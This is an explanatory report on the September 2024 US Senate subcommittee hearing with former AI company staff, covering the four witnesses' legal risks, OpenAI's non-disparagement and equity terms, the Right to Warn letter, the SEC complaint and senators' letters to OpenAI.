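# The September 2024 Senate hearing with former AI company staff: the witnesses' legal risks, preparation and testimony, and what followed

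## The hearing and its four witnesses

On 17 September 2024, four insiders from AI companies testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Insiders are current or former employees and board members who have nonpublic knowledge of an AI company. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

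An insider who thinks a company is taking a dangerous risk can tell its managers, a government agency, a journalist or Congress. The choice matters because the law treats each of these differently and most insiders have signed contracts that limit what they may say. The witnesses at this hearing chose Congress and testified in public under their own names.

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law deals with legal questions about technology and social media. In 2024 its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) was Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Blumenthal's office announced the hearing in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describing it as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, the two-year term that began in January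 2023.

Company leaders had been prominent at the earlier hearings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared at the first, in May 2023, beside an IBM executive and the New York University professor Gary Marcus. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, testified that July. Executives from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA followed in September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of that session. In his opening remarks at the 2024 hearing, Hawley said the executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and that people who had been inside the companies could now help to test their promises.

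The hearing began at 2 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to its web page, *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published a day later, gives the full exchange. Blumenthal asked the witnesses to stand and swore them in. This was the subcommittee's custom and implied no suspicion of these four, but a witness who knowingly lies under oath commits perjury. Each witness then gave a short speech, and Blumenthal entered the longer written statements in the record. Mitchell's ran to twenty pages, while Saunders's was little more than the speech with an open letter attached.

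Each senator had five minutes per round of questions. *Oversight of AI* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official print of its April 2024 hearing on election deepfakes, lists eleven subcommittee members, six Democrats and five Republicans. Six of the eleven asked questions: Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Alex Padilla for the Democrats, and Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn for the Republicans. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, also asked questions, as an attendee noted in CITP Blog's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*. Blumenthal left partway through for a Senate floor vote, and Hawley chaired the hearing until he returned.

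The format leaves little time to pursue a point. Saunders had left OpenAI more recently than the other witnesses had left their companies, yet he answered no questions until Blumenthal began a second round. Blumenthal also did not ask about protecting whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation, until then. Senators can partly make up for the limited time by sending questions afterwards, and two of the four witnesses at the April hearing had replied to such questions in writing.

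### Four careers

Toner served for two and a half years from 2021 on the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, according to *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024). During that time she worked full-time at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre she had helped found in 2019. She left the board in November 2023, the same month that it dismissed Altman, who returned to his post within days. Hawley told her he understood that she had left partly because she felt unable to oversee Altman properly. At the time of the hearing she was still at Georgetown, as director of strategy, and she testified that her views were her own.

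Saunders did technical work at OpenAI, which he described on the forum LessWrong in *William S's Shortform*. He joined in 2021, on the team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team later became the Superalignment team, whose task was to find ways to control systems more capable than their human supervisors. Saunders helped train language models to spot mistakes in other models' output, then worked on a method for using one model to explain the inner workings of another, and ended up managing four people.

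Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, submitted to the subcommittee, Saunders (2024) said he left because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions by itself about AI able to do most human jobs. In May, Fortune (2024) named him among a series of safety staff who had left, several of them senior to him. He then helped write "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter in which current and former staff of leading AI companies asked for freedom to raise concerns about risk, and he attached it to his testimony. The committee listed no current employer for him.

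Mitchell, a computer scientist, was a researcher at Microsoft before joining Google in 2016. There she started a team called Ethical AI and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her, according to her statement (Mitchell, 2024, in *Oversight of AI*). She and her colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that set out what an AI model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. She also co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. She did not say in her statement how or when she left Google. By September 2024 she was a researcher and chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, but she appeared at the hearing in a personal capacity.

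Harris worked on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, countering election interference and working on the governance of AI systems. Just Security's contributor page, *David Harris*, lists his position as research manager. Harris (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that neither team still existed, and he too did not explain in his main statement how he came to leave. He had since moved into teaching and policy, as a chancellor's public scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and senior policy adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, for which he had helped write two state bills on election deepfakes.

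Blumenthal said that all four had left AI companies over concerns about commitment to safety. Saunders's testimony clearly supports that, but the description fits the others less well. Toner's exit was tied to a fight over who should run OpenAI, and neither Mitchell nor Harris gave a reason for leaving in their written statements. The witnesses had also held different kinds of positions. A director learns much of what she knows from the managers she is supposed to supervise, while an engineer sees the work but may not see the decisions above it. Being a director also does not make someone an employee, and most whistleblower statutes protect employees. Mitchell and Harris could speak about how large technology firms treat people who work on ethics and safety, but neither had worked at OpenAI, the company that drew most of the senators' questions about particular safety decisions.

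None of the four still worked for the company whose conduct they were describing. Mitchell came closest to testifying about a current employer, when Harris criticised Hugging Face, where she worked, for continuing to host copies of an image generator whose training data had included images of child sexual abuse. He added that he did not expect her to answer for the company. She replied that she had not known about the issue and would like to follow up.

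### Contracts, secrets and protection

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company knowing that managers cut short a safety test to launch on time. Whether she can safely tell anyone depends first on what she has signed. In a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), an employee promises not to reveal the company's non-public information, which would normally include the test and its results. Such agreements have ordinary uses, and the witnesses did not ask Congress to abolish them. Mitchell suggested that outside auditors should sign NDAs so that companies could show them sensitive training data without making it public.

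A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover statements that are true or already public. Our engineer might break one by calling the launch reckless based only on newspaper reports. Saunders told the subcommittee that OpenAI had given every departing employee an exit agreement containing such a term, which they had to sign or lose their equity.

Equity is a stake in the company that employees receive as part of their pay. It is vested once they have earned it, even if they cannot yet sell it. OpenAI's equity took an unusual form, profit participation units, which according to one of the replies to William S are a contractual right to a part of future profits, without ownership of the company. At a fast-growing start-up, equity can be worth far more than an employee's salary. Vested equity complicates Hawley's contrast between executives with money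 at stake and insiders without it, because former employees who still hold it gain when the company prospers and have something to lose by angering it.

The duty to respect trade secrets does not rest on contract alone. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The internal design of an unreleased model easily fits this definition. The fact that a team had too few days for a test fits it less well, though a company's lawyers might argue otherwise. The signatories of the letter that Saunders attached accepted this limit, asking to be able to raise concerns with the public as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property were appropriately protected.

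Retaliation means harm done to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of equity. It can be hard to prove. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Mitchell argued that companies can therefore punish a whistleblower and deny it. She concluded that existing protections were close to meaningless, "as far as I can understand". She was right to qualify this, since she was writing as a computer scientist and courts do sometimes find that an employer's stated reason was a pretext, though an employee must first be able to afford the case.

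The engineer would hope that her report counts as a protected disclosure, one that a statute shields from retaliation. This usually depends on what the report is about, who receives it, and whether she reasonably believes it to be true. She does not have to be right, but even if she is right about the danger, she may have no protection because she told the wrong person or because the company broke no law.

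The last possibility troubled the witnesses most. Much of what worried them was conduct that creates serious risk without breaking any existing rule, and most whistleblower statutes may not cover reports of it. Toner told Blumenthal that a potential whistleblower would have to guess whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, would consider a concern about AI enough of a financial issue to protect the person raising it. The attendee who wrote for the CITP Blog, who had worked on whistleblower protection, agreed that rights become unclear where regulation lags behind an industry.

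### Telling Congress, a regulator or a journalist

A regulator can demand documents from a company, investigate it and impose penalties. Under some statutes, the person who came forward can get their job back, compensation or a share of the fine. But a regulator can act only within its own field, and in 2024 no federal agency was responsible for the safety of advanced AI as a whole. The SEC could investigate whether a company had misled investors or unlawfully gagged its staff, but the safety of releasing a model was not in itself within its authority.

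A journalist can cover any subject and publish within days, and may be able to keep a source's name out of print. But a newspaper cannot compel a company to answer, and federal whistleblower laws rarely protect private-sector employees who report to the press.

Like a journalist, a congressional committee can take up conduct that breaks no law, and like a regulator, it can summon executives and require documents. It can also put testimony on the public record and, unlike either, propose laws against dangerous conduct that is still legal. This last power made Congress an especially suitable audience for these witnesses, who were complaining largely about a lack of rules. Even so, the Right to Warn letter had not mentioned Congress. It called for channels to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, with going public as a further resort.

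Insiders can use more than one of these routes, as those at OpenAI did in the summer before the hearing. Whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC on 1 July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported their complaint on 13 July, and Senator Charles Grassley cited both the complaint and the report in a letter to OpenAI.

A committee, however, cannot order a witness's reinstatement, restore forfeited equity or pay damages. For those remedies, the witness must go to an agency or a court with a claim supported by a statute or a contract. If OpenAI had sued Saunders after he testified, the senators could have called its executives back to explain the lawsuit, but only a judge could have dismissed it.

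## What the witnesses had signed and what they could lose

Of the four witnesses, only Saunders spoke publicly of having money at stake. He held vested equity in OpenAI, and until May 2024 the company threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Employees first saw the wording of that promise after they had decided to leave, but they had accepted the papers containing the threat much earlier.

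### From joining to leaving

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which vested over time. On 22 May 2024, the news site Vox, which had obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI documents, reported on the incorporation papers of the holding company behind the units. Under these papers, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days would lose even vested units, which start-up workers tend to assume are theirs for good.

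A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, such as a promise not to sue over unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, so an employee who noticed the clause on joining would have had little reason to worry about it. The release that OpenAI gave departing employees contained much more. Anyone who signed it could not criticise the company for the rest of their life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Piper (2024), *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Vox's first report on the subject. They could lose the same equity by breaking the agreement as by refusing to sign it. Signatories also promised not to do anything that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers.

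The secrecy term also affected people who had not signed it. Someone deciding whether to join OpenAI could not learn from former staff what the general release would contain, and outsiders could not tell a satisfied former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet. When Saunders announced his resignation on LessWrong, someone asked why he had quit, and he answered "no comment".

The pressure to sign grew once a person resigned. In a separation letter, OpenAI told people with vested units that they had 60 days to sign "in order to retain such Units". In two cases that Vox reviewed, however, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to read them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is hardly enough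 time to find an employment lawyer, let alone get advice on a long contract that may involve millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Control over sales

OpenAI could also make units worthless to their owner without cancelling them, by keeping the owner from selling them. Google and Meta employees can sell vested shares on the stock market. OpenAI was a private company, worth about $80 billion in May 2024, so its staff had to wait for a tender offer, in which a private company lets current and former employees sell their equity. The incorporation papers gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part.

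Vox reported that one former employee declined to sign the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents and changed its threat. If he did not sign, he would be ineligible for future tender offers and any other sale the company arranged. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Vox asked whether the company had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That might reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it did not rule out excluding someone who refused to sign.

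People with most of their wealth in equity they cannot sell have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that controls the sale, even if it never threatens them. A former OpenAI researcher who had just founded his own company told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was anxious about what would happen to it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and the events of May 2024

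Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign the agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news outlet, valued it at about $1.7 million, and TIME at about $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Because he had not signed, he could also disclose that the agreement existed.

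Piper's first report, which cited his case, came out on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours, according to AIWI. The company also told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Altman repeated the promise on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, wrote that he had not known about it, and apologised.

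The documents Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treated the signatures as a sign that Altman did know. They are good evidence of responsibility but weaker evidence of knowledge, since chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

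Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit terms, in a declaration to a federal court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution.

By 22 May OpenAI had gone further than Altman's apology, removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and saying it would release former employees from existing ones unless the clause was mutual. It also wrote to former staff, including those who had not signed, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had therefore cost him much less than he expected, though he could not have known that at the time.

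### What OpenAI did not give up

The exception for mutual promises left some people under the old terms. A non-disparagement agreement is mutual if the company also promises not to criticise the employee, and senior people who negotiate their own departures seem most likely to have one. Piper had also urged OpenAI to promise that everyone could take part in tender offers, whatever they had signed or said, but it did not. AIWI counts five OpenAI employees who have said publicly that the company released them, while more than 500 people may have signed, by one estimate. The count may be low only because most of them saw no reason to announce their release.

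OpenAI released nobody from the duty of confidentiality, which mattered more to anyone who wanted to give evidence. After May 2024, most former employees could say that OpenAI was reckless, but they might break a contract by explaining why. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement, but he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he was hired and wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak". He and Saunders told TIME in June 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements at leading AI companies made it risky for staff to voice concerns in public, even without non-disparagement terms. On a New York Times podcast that month, Kokotajlo struggled to give examples of recklessness at OpenAI and said his confidentiality obligations made it "tricky". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited the same agreements as a reason for the lack of detail.

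Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. Saunders told the subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also expected foreign adversaries to want such systems. A company in that position needs some legal hold over staff who take information out, and publishing the details of a security hole can help a thief until it is fixed. Mitchell also declined to explain at the hearing how to look for abusive images in training data, in case malicious people were watching, and offered to tell Blumenthal privately.

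Companies also keep information confidential for commercial reasons and to protect people's privacy. A competitor that learns how a company trained its best model saves the cost of working it out, and engineers may handle customers' conversations or colleagues' records. Even the Right to Warn letter accepted that reports should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily. Toner and Mitchell both wanted companies to show such material to independent auditors instead of the public.

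None of this does much to defend OpenAI's non-disparagement term. A confidentiality agreement already protects the secrets, so a ban on criticism isn't needed for that. There may be nothing wrong with paying a departing employee extra to keep quiet about a private quarrel, if the employee is free to decline the money, but OpenAI offered its staff only what they had already earned.

### Was vested equity a kind of wage?

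Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees, told Gazetteer SF in June 2024 that California law treats vested options as wages. An employer must pay the wages it owes and cannot demand a new promise first. On this view, OpenAI's threat never had legal force, and Kokotajlo was free to talk.

California's Labor Code clearly prohibits employers from making workers sign a release to get wages they are owed, but it is less settled whether equity counts as wages. In IBM v. Bajorek (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California law because they were only rights to buy shares. In Schachter v. Citigroup (2009), the California Supreme Court took a broader view of wages that included profit-sharing and restricted stock. But it ruled against an employee who had forfeited shares by resigning before they vested,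 because he had agreed to that condition in advance.

OpenAI's units look more like profit-sharing than like options, which helps Lessig's argument. The company could have replied that its 60-day condition was in the paperwork from the beginning, so nobody had fully earned the units until they signed a release. But OpenAI itself called the units vested, which most employees would take to mean that they had done what they had to do. The condition they had accepted was also a general release. Even if that let OpenAI insist on a waiver of legal claims, it is hard to see why it would oblige someone to sign a lifelong ban on criticism that they had never seen. A simpler objection is that, under general contract law, a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something for it. According to Vox, OpenAI's papers named the vested equity itself as what the employee received for signing.

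Lessig was probably right that OpenAI could not lawfully have cancelled the units of someone who refused to sign, but former employees were still not necessarily free to talk. Wage law might stop a company from confiscating units but still let it exclude their owners from tender offers, and it does not affect confidentiality agreements. People who had already signed the exit agreement would also have had to persuade a court to set it aside, which Kokotajlo did not need to do. Lessig conceded that his clients still worried about liability, and he was considering a lawsuit to protect their right to criticise the company. Because OpenAI backed down, nobody had to test the wage argument in court.

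### What each witness owed

Saunders had signed the agreement. Even if he had taken the full 60 days after his resignation, he would have signed by mid-April, a month before Piper's first report. In June he told TIME that speaking out might cost him equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI had already promised not to cancel anyone's units, but he evidently did not think the promise had removed the risk. The company's control over tender offers gave him a reason for doubt. In September he described the non-disparagement agreement to the senators. Under its original terms, even mentioning it would have been a breach. OpenAI's release from non-disparagement should have covered him if he had the standard agreement, but he was still bound to keep the company's information confidential.

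Toner's obligations came from her seat on the board. Directors owe loyalty to the organisation they govern, which includes keeping its confidences, and they are not free to disclose what they learned in the boardroom after they leave. She told Hawley that she would answer as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and Blumenthal had already said that he respected the limits on what she could discuss. Neither Toner nor Blumenthal explained what those limits were, or whether she had signed anything when she stepped down.

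Toner had no OpenAI equity to lose, because the company's independent directors held none, and Georgetown paid her salary. But her testimony drew on what she called "extensive relationships" with researchers and leaders at AI companies, who might stop confiding in her if she repeated what they said.

Google had dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, according to Whistleblower Network News (2021). Her co-lead, Gebru, had left in December 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Mitchell then searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google suspended her access to its systems. Google later said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise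 concerns about race and gender inequity and about the way Google had dismissed Gebru.

Both accounts could be true. Mitchell may have moved files that Google was entitled to protect, and Google may have enforced its rules more readily against a critic. Without documents, whistleblowers often have only their word against the company's, but copying documents can give the company a lawful ground for dismissing them. Some of Mitchell's former colleagues published an open letter that March asking legislatures to strengthen protections for AI researchers who report harmful technology.

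Mitchell did not tell the subcommittee what she had signed at Google. She said she had tried to work out when a person could blow the whistle and when doing so would break an NDA, and that she had to learn this by herself. In Hendrix's transcript, she describes an insider in that position as alone against a rich company "with lawyers who are set up to harm you".

Less is publicly known about Harris than about the other witnesses. In his testimony he did not mention an agreement with Meta, a severance payment or any equity. Large technology companies routinely require new staff to sign confidentiality agreements, so he probably signed one. What it covered is not public, nor is whether he also promised not to disparage Meta. If he had kept any vested Meta shares, he could have sold them without the company's help.

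### Which risks were live

A company that sues for breach of contract has to show a promise and a breach, and it is generally no defence that the statement was true. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, so honest opinion can fall outside it. Leaving aside the special defences that cover testimony to Congress, the four witnesses faced roughly the following risks.

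| Risk | Saunders | Toner | Mitchell | Harris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | Live: confidentiality | Live: confidentiality, including her duties as a former director | Possible: terms not public | Unknown |
| Trade-secret claim | Possible, if he gave technical detail | Low | Low | Low |
| Defamation claim | Low | Highest of the four | Low | Some, but mainly from companies other than Meta |
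| Loss of equity | Live | None | None known | None known |
| Harm to career | Live | Limited | Had already happened | Limited |

Saunders's remarks about security came from inside knowledge, so OpenAI could have argued that they broke his confidentiality agreement. A trade-secret claim would have been weak, because he gave no technical details and a company does not profit from weaknesses in its own security.

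Toner had the most to fear from a defamation claim because she had accused a particular person. Earlier in 2024 she had said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and Hawley quoted this to her at the hearing. But Altman would have had to show that the statement was false, and her lawyers could have demanded the board's records to show that it was true. Few companies would want to hand over such records, so the danger of a lawsuit was probably smaller than the legal theory suggests.

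Mitchell's criticism of Google was safer. In her written statement she quoted a blog post in which Google said one of its language models could translate Bengali without having seen matching Bengali and English sentences. She wrote that she was sceptical and gave her reasons. Harris took a greater risk in criticising companies that had never employed him, above all Hugging Face.

A known critic may also find it harder to get another job. Mitchell had found a senior post elsewhere after Google dismissed her. According to AIWI, Saunders now works at Anthropic, another AI company. His hiring is only mildly reassuring for other insiders, because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after their own disagreements with Altman over safety, and it may have been more willing than most companies to hire him.

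## Lawyers, complaints and senators' letters before the hearing

Saunders had already taken some of these risks before he testified to the Senate. On 4 June 2024 he, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and ten other current and former AI company staff published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that he later attached to his testimony. Over the next ten weeks, the press reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, and eight members of Congress wrote to the company about how it treated its staff.

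### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Of the four Senate witnesses, only Saunders signed by name.

They argued that AI companies had weak duties to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with the public, so staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Expecting little help from whistleblower law for risks that no rule yet covered, they asked the companies to commit to four principles:

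1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected.
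4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The ban on interfering with vested benefits is broad enough to cover excluding a critic from a tender offer as well as cancelling equity. The promise about confidential information goes furthest of the four, because it would let staff break an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until one does, they wrote, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

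An engineer who knew that managers had cut short a safety test could therefore publish that confidential fact if she had no adequate channel for reporting it. She would still have to keep the model's design secret if the concession on trade secrets applies to all four principles, as the signatories probably intended. They did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate, and a company with a hotline will naturally think it is.

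Responding to the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and mentioned the company's anonymous "Integrity Line" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to AIWI. A company hotline falls well short of the process the signatories wanted, which would also have reached regulators and an outside body. Google did not respond to press enquiries about the letter. Anthropic, which none of the signatories had singled out, also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

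### The complaint to the SEC

Unlike the open letter, which asked companies to behave better, the complaint to the SEC accused OpenAI of breaking the law. An OpenAI whistleblower had contacted Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that specialises in such cases. The firm's Stephen Kohn told Legal Dive that its lawyers read the company's agreements and concluded that they clearly violated the law. The firm filed a formal complaint in June and followed it on 1 July with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair.

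The SEC had a rule against hindering people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) noted that such rules also apply to privately held companies. The whistleblowers were more worried about the technology, but their complaint about the contracts gave the agency something it could act on.

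Kohn's letter to Gensler identified four kinds of unlawful term, which the firm listed in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, so anyone who showed a regulator an unlawful clause would break the contract. They also had to give up the payments the government offers whistleblowers whose reports lead to penalties.

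The consent requirement was probably the most harmful of these in practice. An engineer who wanted to report her managers would have had to tell the company about her plan first. One of the whistleblowers, speaking anonymously in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), took the contracts to mean that OpenAI did not want employees talking to federal regulators.

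OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not deny that the older agreements contained the terms Kohn described. Removing the ban on criticism did not address the consent requirement or the waiver of payments, and a general policy offers little reassurance to an employee whose signed contract appears to contradict it.

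Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure clause, to make the company tell past and present staff about the violations and their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement. He also wanted the SEC to order OpenAI to repair the culture of secrecy these contracts had created. In 2023 the SEC had already fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for confidentiality terms without an exception for whistleblowers, and Monolith Resources $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower payments. As Legal Dive explained, the agency can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement even if the company has never enforced it.

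It is unclear what the SEC did with the complaint. Kohn said in July that the agency had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation, and an SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency does not comment on whether a submission exists. AIWI's account, which extends into 2026, reports no public disclosure of any action. The SEC can investigate and close a case without announcing it, so the lack of disclosure is weak evidence of whether it acted. By the time of the hearing, no public ruling had established which promises made by OpenAI's former staff were void.

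The complaint also shows that an insider who sends a document to a Senate office cannot count on the office to keep it private. The whistleblowers' side sent a copy of the letter to Congress, and The Washington Post obtained it from the office of Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long championed whistleblowers. The publicity may have suited the whistleblowers, one of whom spoke to the newspaper, and their names did not come out.

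### What the senators asked

On 22 July five senators, led by the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, sent Altman twelve questions about safety, security and employment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could penalise people for raising concerns in public, such as the company's power over tender offers. They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same.

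Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. He pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the Integrity Line had opened in March, and that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. NDTV's account mentions no promise about tender offers.

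Grassley wrote the next day. His staff had spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records, which his spokesperson said the company had not yet provided. As an example of what employees should be free to report, Grassley cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Grassley asked only three questions, and they were harder to answer with a general assurance. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. Finally, he asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed in each case. If OpenAI had required consent, it should have had records of these requests. But a low number would not have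 been reassuring, since employees who had to ask the company first might well have decided not to report at all.

OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied through the press that the company's policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. She added that in May it had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). This was broader than the pledge in Kwon's letter, which had kept the exception for mutual agreements, so someone with a mutual agreement could not safely have relied on the press statement. Grassley had set a deadline of 15 August, but no formal written answer to him appears to be public.

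On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, followed up by letter on what Kwon had told Schatz (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. They also requested every version of the employee handbook since January 2022 and the notices OpenAI had sent staff about the change in its agreements.

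Warren and Trahan also asked which document governs if the handbook conflicts with an employment or severance agreement. They wanted an answer by 22 August, less than four weeks before the hearing. The question mattered because OpenAI's defence relied heavily on its policies, but the whistleblowers had complained about its contracts. If the contracts prevailed, the handbook's assurances might give little protection to the people who had signed those contracts.

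### What a promise to senators was worth

If Saunders had criticised OpenAI at the hearing and the company had sued him for disparagement, Kwon's letter would not by itself have given him a contract to enforce, because OpenAI had made its promise to senators and received nothing in return. The notices it sent to former staff in May were more useful. Under California's Civil Code, a written release can end an obligation even if nothing is given in return. If California law governed Saunders's agreement, a notice telling him that he was free of the ban on disparagement should therefore have been enough to protect him.

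The wording of such a notice matters a great deal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes OpenAI as having promised not to enforce the provisions. This is weaker than cancelling them because a company might try to take back a promise. Even then, courts sometimes hold a company to a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would suffer if it were broken. Kwon's letter would have helped Saunders argue that his reliance was reasonable.

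OpenAI's assurances were much less useful to a Senate witness for disclosing confidential information than for criticizing the company. OpenAI said that employees could report to any "government agency", and in American law that term does not normally include Congress. The company may have meant it loosely, but a careful lawyer would not have relied on that phrase to advise a client to reveal confidential information in a public hearing. Saunders had also left the company, and the handbook's ban on retaliation protected employees.

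He also could not have done much if Kwon's assurances had proved false. Knowingly making a false statement in a congressional committee's investigation can be a crime, but only prosecutors can bring the charge. The letter from Schatz and his colleagues may not have counted as an investigation anyway, since they wrote as individual senators. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a month after the hearing. AIWI warned in its review that the policy's protections against retaliation might be voluntary and not legally binding.

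The assurances probably gave witnesses more political than legal protection. A company that had just told five senators it would not silence its critics would have looked terrible suing a critic for speaking to a Senate subcommittee. That would deter a lawsuit, but less so as the senators' attention moved elsewhere.

### Where an insider could get help

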